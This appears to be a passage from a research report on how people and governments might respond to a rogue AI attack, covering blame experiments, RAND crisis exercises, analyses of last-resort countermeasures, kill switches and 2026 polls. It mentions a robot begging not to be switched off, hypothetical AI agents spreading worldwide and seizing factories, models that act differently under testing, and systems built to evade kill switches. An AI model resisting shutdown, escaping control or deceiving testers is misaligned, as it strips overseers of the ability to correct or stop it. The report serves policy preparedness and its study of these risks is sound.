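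Rejecting ChatGPT's offer also took money from the human it represented, so the near-equality may reflect how people treat the human behind the machine. In other respects, people treated that human worse than one who played in person, even before the AI had done anything to them. They offered 4.53 units when ChatGPT would decide whether to accept and 4.81 when a person would. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 49% of the time when ChatGPT chose for the other player and 57% when the other player chose. In a trust game, they trusted ChatGPT with money 62% of the time and a human 73% of the time.

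### Sympathy and the words people use

People can also side with a machine. In 2024 Jianan Zhou and colleagues at Imperial College London had 244 people, aged 18 to 62, play an online ball-tossing game with another human and an AI agent. In some games the other human kept the ball away from the agent. Many participants responded by throwing to the agent more often, as people tend to do for an excluded human. Older participants were more inclined to do this.

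A 2018 German experiment came closer to the decision an operator would face in an emergency. Aike Horstmann and colleagues told participants they could switch off a small robot if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them to leave it on and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen left it on, and the others took longer to switch it off than people who had heard no plea. A trained engineer under orders would presumably be less likely to give in, but a capable AI could also make a much more persuasive plea.

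Neither the ball-tossing agent nor the pleading robot had hurt anybody, so these experiments don't show that people would pity a machine that had. Manoli's second experiment suggests the opposite, since one AI's sabotage reduced people's concern for AIs that had done nothing. Sympathy is more likely to cause trouble before an attack, or while people still doubt that one is happening, than after deaths have been reported.

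Blame might also depend on how journalists and officials describe the system. Some critics discussed in the first section want to drop the word "rogue" because it draws attention away from managers. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this worry on 815 Americans. Most of them read several pages about language models or recommendation systems, written either in human terms, such as how models "think", or in terms of mechanisms. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms and answered questions about losing control of AI.

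The human terms had little or no effect, including on whom people held responsible. A separate group of 97 people read articles about the catastrophic dangers of AI. Afterward, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, and they used more human terms in their own descriptions of a chatbot. The articles didn't noticeably change how much responsibility they assigned to users or developers, however.

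A headline about an AI that "decided" to cut the power would probably influence readers less than the article beneath it. Hou and colleagues caution that the small effects of such language could build up over years, and their main texts were neutral explanations rather than news of an attack. The word "rogue" may have a stronger effect in a story where people are looking for a culprit.

### Where the anger would go

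The prediction that people would turn against AI in general has reasonably good support. Separate teams found that one system's failure damages the reputation of others, and a lethal attack would give people a much stronger reason to generalise than sabotage by an AI office assistant does. But the researchers measured opinions, and a person can rate AI one point lower on a seven-point scale and still use it every day. Demanding that a hospital disconnect its software would be a bigger step.

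The evidence that anger would move to human targets is more mixed. People hold developers and users responsible, and punishing a machine seems to leave some people dissatisfied. Yet participants often blamed an AI that chose a harmful method more than the person who had set it to work, and they blamed the AI no less when the story also included a developer. A company might therefore reduce the blame it receives by stressing how independently its system had acted, but it would also be admitting that it had released something it couldn't control.

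No experiment described here tracked whether the same angry people moved from punishing one target to punishing another. To test that, researchers would have to let participants punish the AI, its user, its developer or AI products in general, charge them for each choice, and see what they did after the AI had been deleted. Participants would also have to feel wronged, which is difficult to arrange ethically. A rude robot or a lost round of a game is a much less serious harm than a death in the family.

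Vignettes also remove the uncertainty that would shape a real response. Carro and Lagnado's participants knew that the AI had chosen to hack the banks. After the blackout, the developer might blame a careless instruction from the electricity company, and the company might say that the agent had ignored the instruction. The public would hear both accounts from people with money at stake. Participants in these experiments also judged alone, with no politician, newspaper or neighbour suggesting whom to blame.

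## Crisis exercises with officials and the emergency options open to states

After an AI attack, officials would have to agree on a plan before they knew the facts. Tabletop exercises reproduce part of that difficulty, and some past participants would influence decisions in a real crisis. Players in one exercise considered measures as drastic as electromagnetic weapons, and a RAND researcher has since examined whether such measures would work.

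### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's Robot Insurgency is the exercise that comes closest to an attack by a rogue AI. RAND ran it four times over two months from the spring of 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour game with two turns, set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator acted as the National Security Advisor.

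In the first turn, a massive cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

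All four groups spent part of the first turn discussing who had done it, because each answer called for a different plan.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | Part for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

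The United States could hardly carry out the first and third plans together, because sending warships towards Taiwan would make it difficult to ask Beijing for help with its data centres.

Since investigators may not be certain for weeks, the choice also depends on which mistake would be worse. Let *p* be the probability that China carried out the attack. Mobilising against China does less expected harm than cooperating with it when

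*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > harm from wrongly mobilising ÷ harm from wrongly cooperating

Suppose one adviser thinks that wrongly mobilising would be three times as harmful as wrongly holding back, because it could start a war while the AI kept spreading. That adviser should want at least 75% certainty that China was to blame before mobilising. Another adviser, who fears that China is about to invade Taiwan, might reverse the ratio and mobilise at 25%, even after reading the same intelligence report. In the experiment on cyberattacks described earlier, the American public wanted about 60% certainty before it supported retaliation, but respondents did not have to consider that they might need the suspect's help.

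Players also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was to blame, which they called "no-regret" options. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Isolating a data centre is easier to reverse than going to war, but "no-regret" is slightly overstated, because it also cuts off every hospital and shop that relies on the data centre. The players themselves asked for better estimates of the social and economic harm that their emergency measures would cause.

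Because players did not know whether more attacks were coming, they favoured more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even if those measures would be disruptive. All four groups wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might have infected, but doubted that the United States could do it. They did not know which machines were in use or which were most vulnerable, and they would need help from the foreign companies that had made many of the robots. Some players proposed building physical switches into the machines, presumably because an infected robot might not respond to a command sent over the network. Two groups raised security and civil rights concerns about such switches.

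Once players learned in the second turn that AI agents were responsible, every group wanted to attack the agents, but none knew how best to do it. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They wanted specialists who could capture and study a copy of the system, and they wanted to understand its motives better so that they could try to communicate with it. Some players in every group thought that defending against AI would require AI. Smith and colleagues don't mention any players wanting to make the agents suffer, so the players probably wanted containment more than revenge.

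All four groups also thought cooperation with China had become vital, and wanted the two governments to set up a private channel before any such crisis. But they worried that China or another state might exploit the confusion. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telephone and data networks, so the government might have no trustworthy way to contact anyone.

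Two groups discussed the public. In the first turn they were anxious to prevent panic, a common fear among officials that disaster research mostly does not support. In the second turn they considered what citizens might do for themselves. Some players argued for something like wartime civil defence, in which civilians might destroy machines that could be dangerous. Others objected that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover, and could make the damage worse. Neither group reached agreement. The objection seems strong except in obvious cases, such as a robot attacking pedestrians, because frightened civilians can't tell an infected pump controller from an uninfected one. But some people would probably destroy machines whatever the government advised.

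Current or former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places in the four games, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the other 33. Only one of the 12 players in the third game had worked in government, while the fourth game consisted of three current or former principals and eight current or former staff. RAND invited the analysts because they knew about AI and its security risks, and it chose many of the officials for similar reasons. A real cabinet would probably include more people who found the idea of a rogue AI absurd. Smith and colleagues do not report the fourth group's choices separately, so readers cannot tell whether the officials chose differently from the analysts.

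The design also influenced some of the results. Players discussed courses of action that RAND had prepared, and in the scenario the government was already considering military options and a shutdown of digital systems. The notetakers were looking for capabilities and plans that players wished they had, and were likely to find some. The conclusion that the United States needs more of both is therefore less informative than the disagreements over China and civilians.

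### Deciding whether there is a crisis

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe ran with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The exercises took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France, and in each country 15 to 20 senior officials acted as cabinet members. They had to ask whether there was an emergency, which was already clear in Robot Insurgency because 26 people were dead.

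The players faced a crisis involving human criminals and an obedient AI. The criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players' own government had publicly backed and funded. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Anyone could download and run it, so the government could no longer solve the problem by putting pressure on one company.

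The officials debated what they were facing during time they could have spent responding to it. They wanted governments to agree in advance on when a series of AI incidents becomes a national crisis. A rogue AI that caused a few dozen small failures might produce the same delay. In the invented blackout, half a million people lose power in one night, and the cabinet meets by morning. If the same agent had switched off one substation a week for forty weeks, the cabinet might never have discussed the outages.

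Officials also found it awkward to act against FlowGPT's developer, because that meant admitting that government had failed and damaging a company in which the state had invested. They could not independently judge how dangerous the model was, so they had to rely on the developer's assessment. A government facing a rogue AI could easily be in the same position, since the company with the logs and expertise would also have the most to lose from answering frankly. The players suggested using public funding and government contracts to obtain more information from developers before a crisis.

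Some of the participants' conclusions were more encouraging. They thought specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk would be more useful than silence or a general warning. They also saw that a crisis brings money and political attention that they could use for lasting preparations. This somewhat supports the hope that a shock would lead to useful reforms, though reforms are easy to promise in a game.

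In *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology describes a simulation it ran in Washington on 8 April 2025. The scenario began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference followed, and then hints that China might have developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at every intellectual task. Players represented American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, as well as foreign governments including China's. One attendee said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such a crisis. The report lists questions that the teams struggled with, including how to verify intelligence and what response would be proportionate, but it doesn't give the decisions they made. The simulation is therefore evidence that participants felt unprepared,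 but it gives little indication of what they would do.

### Whether rivals would cooperate

Every group in Robot Insurgency wanted China's help against the rogue agents. Nobody in the game played China, so the groups could recommend cooperation without anyone refusing it.

In the game Intelligence Rising, teams representing the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies compete to develop AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies usually sided with their own governments. The losing side often used military action to stop the other from deploying its most advanced AI. Governments tended to make policy slowly and reactively. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it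 low priority internally. Teams sometimes agreed to slow down, usually because governments imposed an agreement, but they found it hard to trust one another, and deception was common.

These results are much gloomier than the American players' plans for working with Beijing. Timing may explain part of the difference, because teams in Intelligence Rising were competing for a prize, while the players in Robot Insurgency already faced a common enemy. But a real rogue AI would probably appear during a race, and each government would wonder whether the other was exaggerating the danger to catch up.

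The evidence from Intelligence Rising has obvious weaknesses. It consists of what three facilitators remembered from almost 200 hours of play, and people remember games that ended in war better than uneventful ones. The designers also built the game around a race and wanted it to make players more aware of catastrophic risks, so it is unsurprising that players raced. It is more informative that players found agreements hard to keep, even though good outcomes almost always required coordination.

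A government might attack a rival's AI before any system had escaped. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about when the United States or China might use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other's progress. If governments came to expect such attacks, they would have good reason to suspect each other whenever an AI system caused damage, and would find it harder to believe a rival who truthfully said that nobody had ordered it.

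On 26 March 2025, about 30 people, including Canadian security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, spent a day in Ottawa discussing five possible futures for AI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios* that these ranged from a stall in progress to a superintelligence that nobody could control. For the superintelligence scenario, they list international cooperation to prevent anyone from building such a system, but no response for a government that finds out too late to prevent one. The participants discussed the scenarios rather than playing through a crisis, so they did not have to make decisions under time pressure.

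### Unrest at home

An AI crisis could also set a government against some of its own citizens. RAND ran seven Societal Warfare games, part of its *Infinite Potential* series, between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the games, China exploited Americans' anger about AI safety and jobs lost to AI, first with an influence campaign and then with physical attacks on AI infrastructure. According to RAND's report, the players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence, hacking and sabotage in time to respond. They concluded that even unconvincing hostile messages worked because many people already distrusted the government and AI companies.

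After an attack by a rogue AI, state and local officials could have trouble telling people who destroyed machines out of fear from foreign saboteurs posing as frightened citizens. They might have to deal with both before anyone in Washington had told them what was happening.

Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a republished Axios story, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have also privately worked through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. The executives think the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts people off from banks, the internet or water. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises but said it does not regard the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

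The companies' planning focuses on educating members of Congress, because executives want to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a disaster. This fits the argument that a shock mainly helps people who already have a plan. Governments that expect technical help from the companies in an emergency should remember that the companies will also be defending themselves.

### Officers who take advice from AI

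Armed forces increasingly use AI to identify targets and recommend actions. During an attack by a rogue AI, officers might trust these tools too much and act on false information, possibly supplied by the attacker, or trust them too little and ignore a correct warning. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 West Point cadets for both mistakes in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had attended university.

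Each participant looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong. The researchers sometimes described the adviser as extensively tested and sometimes as still in testing.

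In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%), but the description made almost no difference to civilians.

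West Point's training may explain the gap, but the two groups also differed in skill. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for skill should remove some of this difference, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

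Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that military training did not correct excessive distrust. These figures probably overstate distrust. The researchers counted anyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice, and the number of trials suggests that they included people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch.

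In practice, people do sometimes distrust automated systems too much. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

The experiment did not test the most worrying case, a hostile AI that could be accurate for months and then deliberately give one false answer. Its AI adviser made random mistakes instead. The researchers also could not test whether participants fail to act when a system gives no alarm, a failure that would help an intruder that had silenced a military monitoring system. The cadets' relative caution is mildly reassuring, but identifying an aeroplane in a survey is very different from commanding a unit whose computers may be under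 enemy control.

### Three last resorts

In most AI emergencies, a government would first try local measures, such as disconnecting a network or cutting the power to a data centre. These might fail if an AI had already copied itself around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three measures with worldwide effect that the United States might take alone and at short notice. They would make sense only against a system that posed an imminent and catastrophic threat to humanity and the American government. Vermeer told Vox in *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that people "throw out these wild options" without considering whether they would work or would create as many problems as they solved.

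**A nuclear electromagnetic pulse.** A state could detonate a nuclear weapon high above the Earth to destroy the hardware an AI depends on. The explosion would produce a pulse of energy that can damage electronics and power lines over a wide area. Vermeer thinks this would be viable only if four conditions held, and that they are extremely unlikely to all hold at once.

The electromagnetic pulse would have to disable enough equipment, but ordinary buildings weaken it, and nobody can find out how much damage it would do without setting one off. The United States would also need enough weapons. Vermeer's rough estimate is that a strong pulse over a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 nuclear explosions. The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people, who would lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight any surviving copies. Other nuclear powers would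 also have to not retaliate, although the attack would look like the start of a nuclear war. Where officials know which data centres the AI is using, cutting power to them would do far less harm.

A state could try to shut down the internet to stop an AI from copying itself to more machines and coordinating its existing copies. However, the internet has no central switch, and its designers built it to route around damage. Vermeer considers interfering with how networks direct traffic to one another, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting the places where networks meet.

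Interfering with traffic between networks would require control over many companies, most of them probably outside the United States. Disabling the directory that matches website names to numerical addresses might be easier, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States and the other three are in allied countries. But people need the names much more than computers do, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting networks would be slow and incomplete, because private cables and satellites would still carry traffic. The harm to people would be much more certain than the harm to the AI, since banks, emergency services, traffic systems and factories all depend on the internet. Even a successful shutdown would leave existing copies of the AI running, and officials would have to coordinate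 the search for them without the internet.

Vermeer describes two kinds of AI that could be built to fight a rogue AI, neither of which exists. One, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue system. The other, a "hunter/killer", would find and delete copies of the rogue system. Both would do less direct damage than a nuclear explosion or an internet shutdown.

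A program able to defeat a rogue AI might need much of the independence that made the rogue AI dangerous. It may lose if its makers restrict it heavily, but otherwise they could end up with two systems out of control. The defenders might have an important advantage in computing power, since they could run their program in whole data centres while the rogue system had to steal capacity from scattered machines. Vermeer considers such programs more likely to work than the alternatives, but highly speculative.

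Vermeer suggests that officials could combine the measures by using AI tools against the rogue system, restricting the internet to hinder its spread, and keeping the electromagnetic pulse in case everything else failed. But he doubts that even this combination would be enough, and concludes that existing technical options may offer no effective solution once a dangerous AI has spread worldwide.

This preliminary analysis by one researcher deliberately leaves out measures that need help from other countries or work only in one place, so it does not show that governments would be powerless against every rogue AI. It does suggest that delay would make stopping one much more dangerous. A government might stop a system confined to three data centres by cutting their power, with little harm beyond angering some customers. After the system has spread to thousands of machines on several continents,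 the remaining options all endanger the people they are supposed to protect. Players in Robot Insurgency were therefore probably right to favour isolating suspect data centres before they knew who was responsible.

### How prepared governments are

Governments depend mostly on developers to notice a hostile or misaligned AI early enough to cut it off. Somani and colleagues found that detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and that a model may behave differently when tested. Containment could fail if the system gained control of enough resources before anyone raised the alarm. The researchers recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report serious incidents, protecting employees who speak out, and tracking large concentrations of computing power. They also want developers to hold regular drills.

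Many governments plan for disasters by ranking their likelihood and harm. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that this works badly for AI because experts disagree widely about what is likely. Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging dangers more than two years away, and dangers that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. Ranking can also make plans too narrow. An influenza pandemic headed Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans for it did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

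Mengesha and colleagues propose identifying what a government would need to be able to do across many scenarios, without predicting which will happen. They listed 65 capabilities, such as containing an AI system already in use or mobilising government institutions, and rated 13 of them against scenarios involving loss of control, cyberattacks, biological weapons and the concentration of power. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were essential, so a single gap could ruin the response. Existing institutions seemed able to handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis without special preparation, but less ready for loss of control or a seizure of power.

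The pilot also suggests that the most widely useful capability is not always the most powerful. Mobilising institutions helped in more scenarios than almost any other capability but would have decided the outcome in only 4% of them, whereas containing an AI system already in use would have been decisive in 32%. A government that practised only its meetings and telephone lists would be better prepared for most crises but still unable to stop the AI. The exact figures mean little, because the researchers did the ratings themselves and rated each capability at most twice.

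Companies have begun building kill switches, meant to stop a dangerous AI system quickly. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether such a switch would stop a system designed to evade it. Some American politicians want the law to require one, and *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, promotes the idea. A switch would help most against a system still on its developer's own computers. It would do nothing about an open-weight model that a criminal had downloaded, which was the problem the European officials faced in their second turn.

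### How far the exercises predict real choices

Role-play is a good way to find out which questions would divide the people in charge. Players with different backgrounds repeatedly disagreed or hesitated over the same questions, such as whom to blame and how much of a country's infrastructure to turn off, so the difficulties probably did not come only from the personalities of one group. Governments can work on these questions in advance by agreeing on thresholds for action, opening a communication channel with Beijing, or deciding what they would ask civilians to do.

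Exercises cannot measure how often officials would make a particular choice. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to attack the rogue agents. But even if the groups had been a random sample of all possible cabinets, and only 47% of cabinets would make that choice, all four groups would still make it about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The result would therefore be compatible with anything from about half of cabinets to all of them choosing to attack. In fact, RAND picked the players and gave every group nearly the same script, so the groups were not a random sample.

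It is also hard to guess which way players' behavior differs from that of real officials. Players may be bolder because nobody dies if they are wrong. They may also be calmer, since they have slept, their families are safe, and the game ends after two hours. They don't have to deal with a general resigning in protest or a newspaper publishing the plan halfway through the meeting. The script also established who or what was to blame a week into the scenario, whereas a real president might have to choose between confronting China and asking for its help without ever being sure.

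More games would help if researchers ran them as experiments. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players a way to identify the attacker quickly, or better-protected infrastructure, to see whether either helps. If researchers randomly assigned enough groups to play with or without faster attribution, they could measure its effect on the decision to mobilise. RAND's *Infinite Potential* series included 26 more games on loss of control between June 2025 and February 2026, but they covered five scenarios, so only about five groups played each one.

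## What the public says about dangerous AI and what it has done

Players in the crisis exercises could only guess how frightened citizens would behave. Pollsters surveyed the public repeatedly in 2026, before and after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. Most Americans said they were worried about AI and wanted companies to slow down. Few have acted on these views, and those who have were mostly angry about something other than a rogue AI.

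### Opinion before and after July 2026

Americans were turning against AI well before the break-in. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in a March telephone poll of 1,397 adults, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes a similar rise over the year to May 2026, though this only returned opinion to about its 2023 level.

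The Quinnipiac University Poll repeated its question in late September, after a researcher had publicly quit the AI company Anthropic over fears of human extinction and the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. In the September release, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% expected more harm.

| Answer | 2025 | Spring 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
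| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31% | 39% | No figure |
| I oppose an AI data centre in my community (Quinnipiac) | No figure | 65% | 72% |

Opinion on this measure did not detectably change after an alarming summer, although it had moved 11 points in the year before that summer. But the question is about daily life, so someone who had become much more afraid of a rogue AI could have given the same answer both times.

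Opposition to local data centres rose 7 points between the March and September polls, and the rise is probably real. The Korean journalist 최 reports in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* that the September poll reached 1,202 adults, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The March poll's margin was 3.3 points, so the margin for the difference between the two is about 5 points.

Other polls taken that autumn found a great deal of worry:

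- **Reuters/Ipsos** questioned 1,277 adults in a four-day poll that ended on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. A slowdown in AI development would be a good thing, said 55%, while 13% thought it would be bad.
- **CBS News and YouGov** questioned 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.
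- **AP-NORC**, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre in Chicago, released a poll in October in which 64% thought AI was developing "too fast" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, as the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports.

These answers are hard to attribute to the summer's events because Americans had given similar ones earlier. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. When Reuters/Ipsos offered a similar choice nine months later, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead. The polls differed in wording and sample, so the lower figure isn't evidence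 that caution had declined, but the results don't show a surge in caution either.

### A rise of three points

Reuters/Ipsos did find one change after the summer. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the pollster began asking in March. A newspaper could easily present this as growing public alarm about rogue AI.

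Some of the difference between any two polls comes from the luck of who answers. The standard error measures how large that luck tends to be. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,215 adults for Reuters on 21–24 August, and if the 36% comes from that survey, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,215 + 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

The 95% range, about two standard errors either side of the result, runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7, so sampling noise alone could account for the whole change. Pollsters weight some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population, which makes the true error slightly larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point rise, Ipsos would have needed about 4,100 people in each poll.

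Even a real rise would not show that the Hugging Face break-in had changed people's minds, because OpenAI disclosed it in July, before both polls. The Anthropic resignation and the companies' calls for a slowdown, which 69% of respondents said they had followed in the news, came between the two polls. Politicians were also campaigning for the November midterm elections, in which data centres had become an issue. People had been growing more worried about jobs for at least a year. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025.

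A pollster could separate these causes better with a survey that was already under way when an incident became public. People interviewed the day before and the day after have had nearly the same exposure to news about jobs and electricity bills, so a sharp difference between their answers would suggest that the incident caused it. The pollster would still have to check that the same kinds of people answered on both days, and question them again a month later to see whether the change lasted.

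### How many people expect a catastrophe

Estimates of how many Americans fear that AI could wipe out humanity range from about a quarter to about three-quarters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. In September the firm Public First asked 2,064 adults a version of the question for Politico, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) lists the answers. Ipsos also asked 2,545 adults in October, in a poll covered by ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

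| Poll in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Public First for Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Ipsos for ABC News, October | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
| The Argument, May–June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

Most of this spread probably comes from differences between the questions. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can truthfully say they are "somewhat concerned" about it without thinking it likely. The 73% is therefore a better guide to how many people would take a warning seriously than to how many expect a catastrophe.

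Wording matters almost as much for milder questions. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% choose that answer. Quinnipiac offers no middle answer, which helps explain why it finds many more people expecting harm. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys with different questions and found more negative than positive views in every one.

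Roser left out polls of people who had signed up to take surveys, because such panels can give badly biased results. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. The Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel at random, asked the same question and got 3%. YouGov, which ran the CBS poll, also uses a panel that people choose to join, so its figures deserve somewhat less trust than Quinnipiac's or Gallup's.

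### Slowing, stopping and switching off

Support for halting AI development depends heavily on the alternatives offered, because someone who would prefer a slowdown will choose a pause if the only other option is carrying on as before. Quinnipiac offered four options in September, and 30% of respondents chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose slowing down. Public First made people choose between pausing and continuing, and 48% of Americans chose the pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers had proved the technology safe.

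A pause would stop companies building new systems, but after an attack a government would have to decide whether to disconnect systems that people already use, or even attack the computers they run on. The closest polls have mostly asked how future systems should be designed. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters want companies to build the most powerful AI only if people can shut it down and keep it under control. The institute advocates AI regulation, but the AP-NORC result on human control is similar. In September, Common Dreams reported, the polling firm Data for Progress found that more than two-thirds of voters supported a bill that would pause advanced development and ban superintelligent systems capable of resisting shutdown.

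Respondents can say that an AI should have an off switch without having to consider what they would give up to use it. A question that names a specific hardship would be a better guide to behaviour in an emergency. For example, pollsters could ask whether people would accept three days without card payments while engineers searched the banks' computers for a rogue agent. They could vary the number of days, and the certainty that the agent was there, to find the point at which people withdraw their support.

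The polls also don't measure whether people would want to retaliate against an AI, but answers to one Quinnipiac question suggest whom they would suspect. In September, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. So after an unexplained attack, many Americans might suspect people before they suspected a rogue system. They would also be slow to believe the company involved, since three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the ABC poll, about half trusted neither political party to handle AI.

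Party loyalty could complicate the response, as it did during COVID-19. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The AI Policy Institute called partisan differences "negligible" in June, which is true of some questions but not of this one. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

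People may also fear an AI more if they think it has feelings. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. Among the public, 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience, defined as the ability to perceive and feel from a single point of view, would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14% disagreed. Among the AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed.

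Each participant saw only seven of the fourteen statements in that part of the survey, so roughly 400 members of the public rated this one, and the 59% could be off by about 5 points. Most of them also thought the systems they were judging did not yet exist. Still, the result suggests that seeing a mind in a machine does not always make people gentler towards it. A strong majority also wanted to hold such systems accountable for their actions. If an AI attacked people and appeared to be conscious, the public might well be more frightened of it and more willing to blame it.

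### Opinion outside the United States

Public First put Politico's questions to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries between 13 and 15 September. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that support for a pause ranged from 45% to 51%, and support for continued development from 31% to 40%, so more people in every country wanted a pause than wanted to continue. In each country, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Only Britain reached 51% support for a pause, and the margin of error was 2.2 points, so Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* overstates the result when it describes a majority in favour across the United States, Canada and Europe.

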